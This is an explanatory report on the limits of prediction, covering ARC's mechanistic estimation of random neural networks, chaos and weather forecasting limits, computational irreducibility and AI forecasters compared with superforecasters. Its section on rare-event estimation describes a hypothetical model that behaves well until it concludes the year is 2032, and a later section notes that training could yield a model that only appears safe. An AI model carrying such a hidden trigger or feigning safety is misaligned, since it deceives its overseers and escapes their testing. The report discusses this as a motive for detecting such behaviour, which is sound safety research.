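ARC's clearest success is on neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n units in each layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and then outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, and the inputs independently from a standard normal. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over these random inputs.

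Their method, *cumulant propagation*, passes a summary of the whole distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. The summary consists of *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method has five steps:

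1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and the rest are 0.
3. Apply the layer's weights. If W is the weight matrix, the means m become Wm and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each order. This step adds no error.
4. Apply ReLU. Replace it with a polynomial that fits best where each unit's input is most likely to fall, and calculate approximate cumulants of the result.
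5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer. The mean at the output is the estimate.

The method makes errors because it omits cumulants above order K. Suppose two units output max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU. The first two outputs each have variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If the difference were Gaussian, the average final output would be √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329.

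| Cumulants used | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Up to second order | 0.329 |
| Up to fourth order | 0.313 |
| Exact answer | 0.282 |

The Gaussian estimate is 17% too high, partly because the difference is exactly zero whenever x₁ and x₂ are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Using the fourth-order cumulant removes about a third of the error. Widening the network reduces the error far more, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. If the last unit added 128 outputs like the first and subtracted 128 like the second, the Gaussian estimate would be about 0.04% too high.

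The covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, but the variance of a single unit does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a more accurate calculation for terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When they removed this refinement, wider networks no longer gave smaller errors.

### Comparison with sampling

Reaching a mean squared error of order ε² by sampling takes 1/ε² runs. Each run multiplies by n × n matrices, which takes time of order n², so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version of their method takes time of order n/ε², which is smaller by a factor of n.

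The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as n grows and that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Its error is an average over random weights. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, though the researchers expect the result to extend to it. At width 256, the theorem suggests a saving of about 256 times, but it doesn't specify the constant factors, which could cancel the saving at any particular width.

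Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 show how much of the saving remains. The researchers ran each network about 17 billion times to get the correct answers.

| Hidden layers | Performance of the best versions against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better, and over 100 at some budgets |
| 8 | Better at low orders, but worse once K reaches 4 |

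These figures compare accuracy for the same number of arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

The advantage is larger for rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output 1 if a value exceeds a high threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. Their method used about as much computation as sampling with 5,695 runs. For probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, its error was under 30% of the true value. Sampling would need more than six million runs to do as well, and with only 5,695 it does worse than always guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative tested at probabilities down to about 1 in 50 million.

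Such small probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when circumstances change. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes an AI model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write news reports that convince the model of this. But they could describe a range of possible reports, with random names and events, of which a tiny fraction would be convincing. A good estimator could then detect from the model's weights that the bad behaviour is possible, even if no tester produces a report that triggers it.

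Depth is still a serious weakness of the method. In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on it, and ARC acknowledged in the announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers and a width of 256. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and kept the same width (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

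*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entry in the deeper round, runs each network on a fixed set of carefully chosen inputs. Its score, which combines accuracy with computation used, was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary random sampling. It still averages over observed outputs, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. For deep networks, choosing samples more carefully may be a strong alternative to avoiding sampling.

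### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on the weights being random, which keeps high-order cumulants small. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only low orders would miss them. ARC hopes to identify the important ones by updating an explanation at each training step, but it has not yet shown that this works.

ARC's results on trained networks so far are limited to very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers tried to derive the accuracy of three of these networks from their weights.

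| Parameters | Length of list | True accuracy | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that matches sampling |

Researchers divided the smallest network's possible inputs into regions where its output follows a simple linear formula. From these formulas, they found that the network makes mistakes on about one list in 13,000, and only when the two numbers in the list are almost equal. Finding this by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, so this approach would be infeasible for a large network.

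In the network with 432 parameters, the researchers worked out what some of the 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number read so far, excluding the latest. But most of the other units have many connections, and the errors in the approximate descriptions built up. The researchers never turned their partial understanding into a competitive estimate of accuracy. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone".

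There is also some evidence from larger networks, but only for methods that still use some sampling. Hilton and Gabriel Wu estimated how often small language models, with one to four layers, would rank a particular unlikely word first. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best of their methods based on the model's internals splits the final internal state from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. It assumes the two parts are independent, which lets it build a million artificial cases from 1,000 real runs.

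This method beat plain sampling, but both did worse than importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to produce the rare word. The case for analysing trained networks therefore rests on the hope that better methods of analysis will be found.

### Predicting a chess match without playing it

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any other method of estimation if it has information about how the system's parameters were chosen. In their example, if the conjecture holds, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

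Elo ratings already predict such results, but they are not mechanistic, because they rely on past games. A mechanistic estimate would also have to account for any weakness, like KataGo's, that affected the match but that past games had not revealed. In the discussion below his post, Christiano says that a good explanation of a chess network should also help people find some of the positions where it fails.

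Playing 2,500 games gives a win rate to within about one percentage point. A mechanistic method would have to match that accuracy in the same amount of time, which is a demanding standard. The main argument for the conjecture is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. This argument makes a good method plausible if someone already understands both networks, but it doesn't show that anyone could gain that understanding with reasonable effort.

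Cumulant propagation is also of little help here, because it relies on sums of many small effects, while a single pawn move can decide a chess game. The analysis would have to follow both networks' choices through dozens of moves, and there is no obvious way to summarize the range of possible positions briefly. Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model. The chess transformer from the previous section has 270 million parameters, 625,000 times as many as the network that ARC failed to explain. No one has yet tested the conjecture on chess, and the results on random networks give little reason to expect success soon.

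### Objections to the agenda

The most detailed criticism comes from a former ARC researcher, in a series of posts called *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One objection is that an explanation of limited length can't cover everything a network does, so there must be a way to choose which parts to include. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* calls this problem crucial for explaining anything interesting, and says it "seems extremely hard". ARC plans to use training to make this choice, by rewarding explanations according to how much of the important behaviour they account for. No one has shown how to do this for a large network.

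Another difficulty is that some facts have no mechanistic explanation. No analysis of a chatbot's weights can show how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to measure it. Winer's answer is that sampling is acceptable for learning about the world, because nothing has optimised the world to fool observers. The model's own behaviour needs mechanistic analysis, because training could produce a model that only appears safe. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply, because a trained model's weights contain a lot of information about the world. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the details.

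The estimator also needs a precise definition of the event. "The system deceived its user" is harder to define than "a number exceeds 3". A commenter on Christiano's post argues that whether an action is harmful depends on people's intentions and circumstances, which no analysis of the weights could reveal. Testing by sampling has the same problem, and better estimation wouldn't solve it.

Christiano describes the work as a gamble. He thinks it very likely that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

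## What no shortcut can predict

The methods so far all depend on finding structure in a problem, but even a predictor that finds all of it cannot predict some outcomes. It may lack facts about the present, or it may have them but need more time to compute the result than the event itself takes. The people it is predicting may also hear the prediction and change what they do. Better instruments help only with missing facts and faster computers only with slow computation, so neither helps when someone hears a forecast and does the opposite.

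### How chaos limits a forecast

A simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Starting from 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816 and 0.632. The gap doubles at every step, so someone who knows the starting number only to the nearest thousandth knows almost nothing about the result after ten steps. More computing power doesn't help, because the rule is already easy to compute and the later results depend on digits that weren't measured.

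This is a very simple chaotic system. If an error starts at size δ and grows exponentially at rate λ, its size after time t is δe^(λt). A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the *prediction horizon*:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds (ln 1,000)/λ to the horizon, which is about ten doubling times. Another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more.

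| System | Approximate doubling time | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Path of one air molecule | 0.02 nanoseconds | 0.2 nanoseconds |
| Large weather systems | 1 day | 10 days |
| Orbits of the inner planets | 3.5 million years | 35 million years |

Chaos matters to a planner only if errors double quickly compared with the length of the plan. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of a molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but that chaos in the planets' orbits is too slow to matter for a voyage to Mars.

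### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

According to the formula, a sufficiently precise measurement would allow a forecast of any length. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be less predictable than that. His 1963 model of chaos could not show this because, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, its equations don't describe how flows of different sizes, such as gusts and jet streams, interact. Lorenz argued that errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones.

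Suppose a forecast is good for seven days, and better instruments capture motions half as large as before. If errors in these smaller motions double twice as fast, the improvement adds 3.5 days. Halving the size again adds 1.75 days, the next halving adds 0.875, and so on. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, so no improvement in the instruments can extend the forecast beyond two weeks.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz used the term "butterfly effect" to mean this fixed limit, not just sensitivity to small changes. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the exact equations of fluid flow imply such a limit. The main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy that does not fit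 them. The distribution matters because the limit disappears if small motions have too little energy.

In the Physics Today letter *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argue that friction in the air would wipe out a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat before it could grow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in large-scale motions may often limit forecasts of regional weather.

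Researchers usually estimate the limit by running a physics simulation twice from almost identical starting states and seeing how long the runs stay similar. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), did this with starting differences a thousandth as large as the uncertainty in present-day measurements. In their most detailed simulation, the energy of the difference in winds grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where there was rain. After two days, the growth slowed to about one doubling a day.

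| Source of estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Selz and Craig's physics simulations | 12–13 days |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019), with measurement errors cut to a tenth | About 15 days in the mid-latitudes |
| Other detailed twin simulations | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages of many forecasts (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) | Up to about 23 days |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers define a useful forecast differently. Selz and Craig set the limit at the time when the energy of the difference reaches a quarter of its final level. They cite an estimate that small-scale errors would dominate only if measurement errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Forecasters could therefore gain several days from better measurements before Lorenz's limit became the main obstacle.

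### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used the learned weather model GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They ran the model from a recorded starting state and compared the forecast with what happened. They then calculated how each number in the starting state affected the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce it, and repeated this over longer and longer periods.

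They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 starting times, they used periods of up to 32 days. By the usual standard, these forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they were measurably better than chance for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim argue that if the atmosphere were predictable for only two weeks, no starting state should produce useful forecasts for so long. They think errors in small motions may have little effect on large ones.

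Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. A good fit made with hindsight doesn't show that a process is predictable. Suppose someone records thirty coin tosses, writes heads as 1 and tails as 0, and uses the results as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Repeatedly doubling that number, as in the first example, reproduces every toss but gives no information about the next one.

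The GraphCast test was much harder than this, because the adjustable starting state contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the longest record GraphCast had to match. Still, other evidence suggests that many of the adjustments corrected errors in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by at most 21%.

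In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself separately for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state, so a good fit can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if Pangu-Weather's forecast improved as well. With this restriction, the gain in GraphCast's pressure forecasts from the new starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Vonich and Hakim now say possible overfitting makes their interpretation of the 30-day result less certain.

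### What learned weather models miss

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring how fast tiny errors grow. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig found that relying on Pangu-Weather would lead researchers to conclude, wrongly, that weather is predictable without limit. In 2026 they tested six learned models, and none reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way.

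In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, so better measurements extended the forecast without limit. In GraphCast, tiny errors did grow rapidly at first, and the forecast limit was 15 to 17 days, but the rapid growth came from numerical noise. In two other models, the rapid growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four models that produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

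Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to training data that leaves out small, fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that predict 24 hours and one hour at a time. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics simulation, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. The comparison is confounded because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives ordinary errors more chances to compound.

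Their experiment with an artificial system of 8 slow and 256 fast variables gives stronger evidence. They trained identical networks on different amounts of detail, and the network given complete data predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than the one given only the slow variables at longer intervals. Leaving out details can therefore improve a forecast, because the network learns the average effect of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors.

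Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states, so running a physics simulation backwards fails almost immediately. The networks had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

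This weakens the case for 30-day predictability, since GraphCast could follow the recorded weather for a month while misrepresenting how tiny errors grow. But the physics simulations behind the two-week estimate are models too, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that differing from them does not by itself make a learned model wrong. The two-week estimate has better support but has not been proven.

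### When running a process is the only way to predict it

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome substantially faster than running it. A predictor can know the starting state of such a process perfectly and still lack the time to work out what follows. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule.

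Some automata do have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Running the rule for 1,024 steps to find the value of one cell takes about a million updates. But checking two starting cells is enough, because the value is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to the left and right started as 1.

In Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both neighbours are all 1. A row with a single 1 develops as 0001, 0011, 0111, 1101. Nobody knows a general shortcut like the one for Rule 90. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

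Wolfram's definition depends on what counts as "substantially faster". Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved a precise counterpart in 2006 by showing that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*. The problem is to find the value of a given cell after t steps. Running the rule solves it in polynomial time, with about t² updates. "P-complete" means that every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated efficiently into this one.

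If many processors running in parallel could always predict the state of Rule 110 after t steps in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of t, they could speed up every polynomial-time problem in the same way. Most theorists think such a general speedup is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem therefore makes an enormous speed-up from parallel computing unlikely in the worst case, but it allows smaller savings. For example, a table can store the middle eight cells eight steps later for each of the 16.8 million patterns of 24 cells, so that one lookup replaces 64 updates. The theorem also applies to predicting the exact value of any cell from any starting row, and most people want to know less than that.

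### Simpler rules for coarser questions

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), argued that physicists usually want only a coarse description. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and looked for a rule that predicts the coarse cells directly. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) states the condition that such a rule must meet:

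simplify the starting row, then run the new rule = run the original rule, then simplify the result

This is bisimulation, the condition for safe state abstraction, applied to a process without chance or choice.

Rule 146 is a simple example. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The patterns look random. Dividing the row into blocks of three gives a coarser row, in which a cell is 1 if its block is 111 and 0 otherwise.

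Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row. So after three steps, a block is 111 only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start. The coarse rule is that a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. We can predict a coarse cell at any later time by checking only whether the starting row had a long enough run of 1s around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including some he considered irreducible. Even Rule 110 has a coarse rule that is much simpler and predictable. That rule doesn't predict individual cells, so it doesn't contradict the P-completeness theorem.

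A coarse rule can exist without being useful. From a random starting row, a given block is 111 after three steps of Rule 146 with probability 1 in 512, and after six steps with probability 1 in 32,768. The coarse rule therefore soon predicts 0 almost everywhere, while the individual cells keep changing. In the extreme case, replacing every block with 0 always meets the condition but predicts nothing. Coarse-graining solves a prediction problem only if someone needs the coarse quantities, as an engineer needs temperature and pressure.

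### Functions designed to have no shortcut

Cryptographers build functions that leave no useful pattern at any level of detail. One such function, SHA-256, turns any file into 256 bits in a fraction of a second. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows how to predict even one of them better than chance without doing the computation. Finding a file that gives a particular output by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, or more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion attempts per second.

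Whether a process has a shortcut can depend on what the predictor knows. In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that required squaring a number about 80 trillion times in succession, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number n. He expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Rivest could work out the answer quickly because he knew the two prime numbers whose product is n.

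The same shortcut works for n = 33, which is 3 × 11. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, whose remainder after division by 33 is 16. Someone who knows the factors can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, divide 1,024 by 20 to get a remainder of 4, and reach the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. For someone who doesn't know the factors of a large n, the fastest known method is to do every squaring in order.

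### People who respond to a prediction

Suppose a traffic app forecasts that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, so that the actual share is 0.8 − 0.6p. If the app forecasts 80%, 32% take the bridge, and if it forecasts 32%, about 61% do. The only accurate forecast is 50%. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast exists if people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond.

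Sometimes more than one forecast would prove correct. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank is safe, depositors leave their money there and the bank survives. If the forecaster announces that the bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. The forecaster is therefore partly choosing what happens.

In other cases, no announced forecast can be accurate. Suppose a man hears a prediction of whether he will raise his hand and always does the opposite. Every prediction he hears will be wrong, even if the forecaster knows everything about his brain and has unlimited computing power. A prediction kept in a sealed envelope could still be right. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether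 the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

An opponent can also avoid being predictable by acting at random. If someone uses a good source of randomness to choose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, the best predictor wins one game in three on average, the same as any other player. People who try to choose randomly without help usually fall into patterns that a good predictor can exploit.

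### The argument that superintelligence is not omniscience

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that intelligence has limits. Their post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily great cognitive ability or computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. They respond to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intellect with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the whole future. Their argument has five main steps:

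1. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially.
2. Some uncertainty always remains, because instruments have limited precision, theories and calculations are approximate, outside forces interfere, and atoms are subject to heat and quantum effects.
3. Reliable predictions of a chaotic system's exact behaviour are therefore possible only for a limited time, however intelligent the predictor is.
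4. Some of the systems that people care about are chaotic, probably including parts of the human brain.
5. Intelligence is much less useful where it can't improve predictions, so even a superintelligence faces low ceilings on some tasks.

The first three steps are sound. Suppose each bounce in a game of pinball multiplies an error in the ball's position by five. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then grows to more than a centimetre by the twelfth bounce.

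The fourth step is less certain. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can each behave chaotically or non-chaotically. They accept that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether it amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to affect behaviour. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

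They also argue that chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to emulate a brain on an ordinary computer. An emulation would normally replace each neuron with a simple model. If neurons are chaotic, there may be no simple model accurate enough, and the emulation might have to include individual proteins or even atoms. If so, people who treat the difficulty of brain emulation as an upper limit on the difficulty of building human-level AI should raise that limit.

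### Planning without exact predictions

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that people can reliably do unlikely things, such as travelling to the Moon. The commenter argues that some systematic process in the brain must explain this, because chaos by definition doesn't produce predictable, useful results, and that a computer could therefore replace the chaotic part with random numbers. The objection is convincing for building AI. An emulation that behaves as a person *might* have behaved is enough for that purpose, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular person will do next Tuesday.

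Long-run averages can also stay predictable after individual events become unpredictable. In the doubling example, almost every starting number gives results above 0.5 about half the time in the long run. Similarly, if each recipient of a fraudulent message has an independent 1% chance of replying, the sender can't tell who will reply but can expect about 1,000 replies from 100,000 messages, give or take 30. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, but add that in some more complicated systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

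The fifth step of the argument is the weakest, because a planner can often succeed without long-range predictions. One commenter points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. Frequent corrections also reduce the need for long-range predictions. An error that doubles every second grows about a millionfold in 20 seconds if left alone, but only about 7% between corrections if a controller observes and corrects the system every tenth of a second.

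Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a small push in the right direction has a large effect later. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system on a regular path.

Steering also has limits, because it needs continued contact and accurate short-range predictions, and other people can resist it. One commenter points out that ordinary people already manipulate one another without being superintelligent. Another replies that someone whose mind is chaotic enough might still escape an AI's influence by going on a nature retreat. Both could be right, since some manipulation, such as fraud, only has to work until the victim sends the money.

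The limit on prediction may also be far above human ability. As another commenter says, the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient doesn't imply that it could not greatly outperform people. Someone looking at the sky may be able to forecast a day or so ahead, while computer forecasts are useful for around ten days, so a two-week limit on weather forecasts leaves room for forecasts far better than unaided human ones. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for wars, elections and markets, and chaos theory alone can't show how close the best human forecasters already are to such a limit.

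## AI forecasts of human affairs compared with the best people

Nobody has a reliable simulator for wars, elections or markets. The most direct way to test whether machines predict them better than people is to ask both the same questions before the answers exist. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. The strongest human forecasters are *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. It is much less clear whether the AI systems are more accurate, or how they would do on the questions a planner needs to ask.

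### Brier scores and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the first section used to compare a person with a program. If p is the stated probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, 0.163, is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers convert the Brier score to a *Brier Index*, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. The forecaster above scores about 60.

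Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule, where lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 90% gives 0.25.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Calibration alone is not skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. Conversely, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that an overconfident forecaster can still get a good Brier score by separating likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident probabilities would mislead anyone who has to weigh them against the stakes of a decision.

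### How AI forecasters work

Most AI forecasters are language models inside a program that runs searches and combines results. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence on each, and discards irrelevant or outdated material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against. One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one of five independent runs, the probability fell from 50% to 5% because such renamings usually fail, then rose to 65% after the forecaster found that Google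 Maps had changed its label. It ended at 28% because WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that someone has to redraw. The other four runs missed this point, and the average of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas did not show the name in time. Averaging usually helps because the errors of separate runs partly cancel, but here it raised the forecast above that of the only run that had considered the map images.

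Some developers also train the model on questions whose answers they already know. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability many times for each question, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that earned good scores.

Researchers test what each part contributes by adding or removing it while keeping the rest the same. The table combines results from Wang and Murphy, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others.

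| Addition | Tested on | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for evidence | 8 models, 287 questions | Brier Index up 3.4 points on average | Wang and colleagues |
| Running summary and probability | 3 models, 400 questions | Brier Index up 3.0 and 2.0 for two Gemini models, no clear change for GPT-5.4 | Murphy |
| Supplying base rates | Murphy's forecaster | Negligible | Murphy |
| Averaging ten runs | GPT-5.1 with search, 1,587 questions | Brier score down 6.6% | Yuan and colleagues |
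| Reinforcement training | An open model, gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus baseline score up from 38.6 to 45.8 | *AI forecasting in 2026* |

Supplying the *base rate* (how often similar events have happened before) made little difference to Murphy's forecaster, which found better data by searching. Adjusting the final probabilities with a formula fitted to past results improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, but made Yuan's GPT-5.1 forecasts slightly worse.

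The gain from searching depended on how much a model read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of Wang's eight models without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points from searching. Even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always forecasting 50%.

### The parity result on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series, such as whether a share price will be higher on a later date, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and a better score of 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in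 late 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

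The human evidence is old and fairly small. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved, along with 521 data questions. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it does this by comparing each forecaster with the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, gives these results:

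| Forecaster | Improvement on the market's Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 |
| Cassi's system | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 |

The intervals overlap almost completely. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck.

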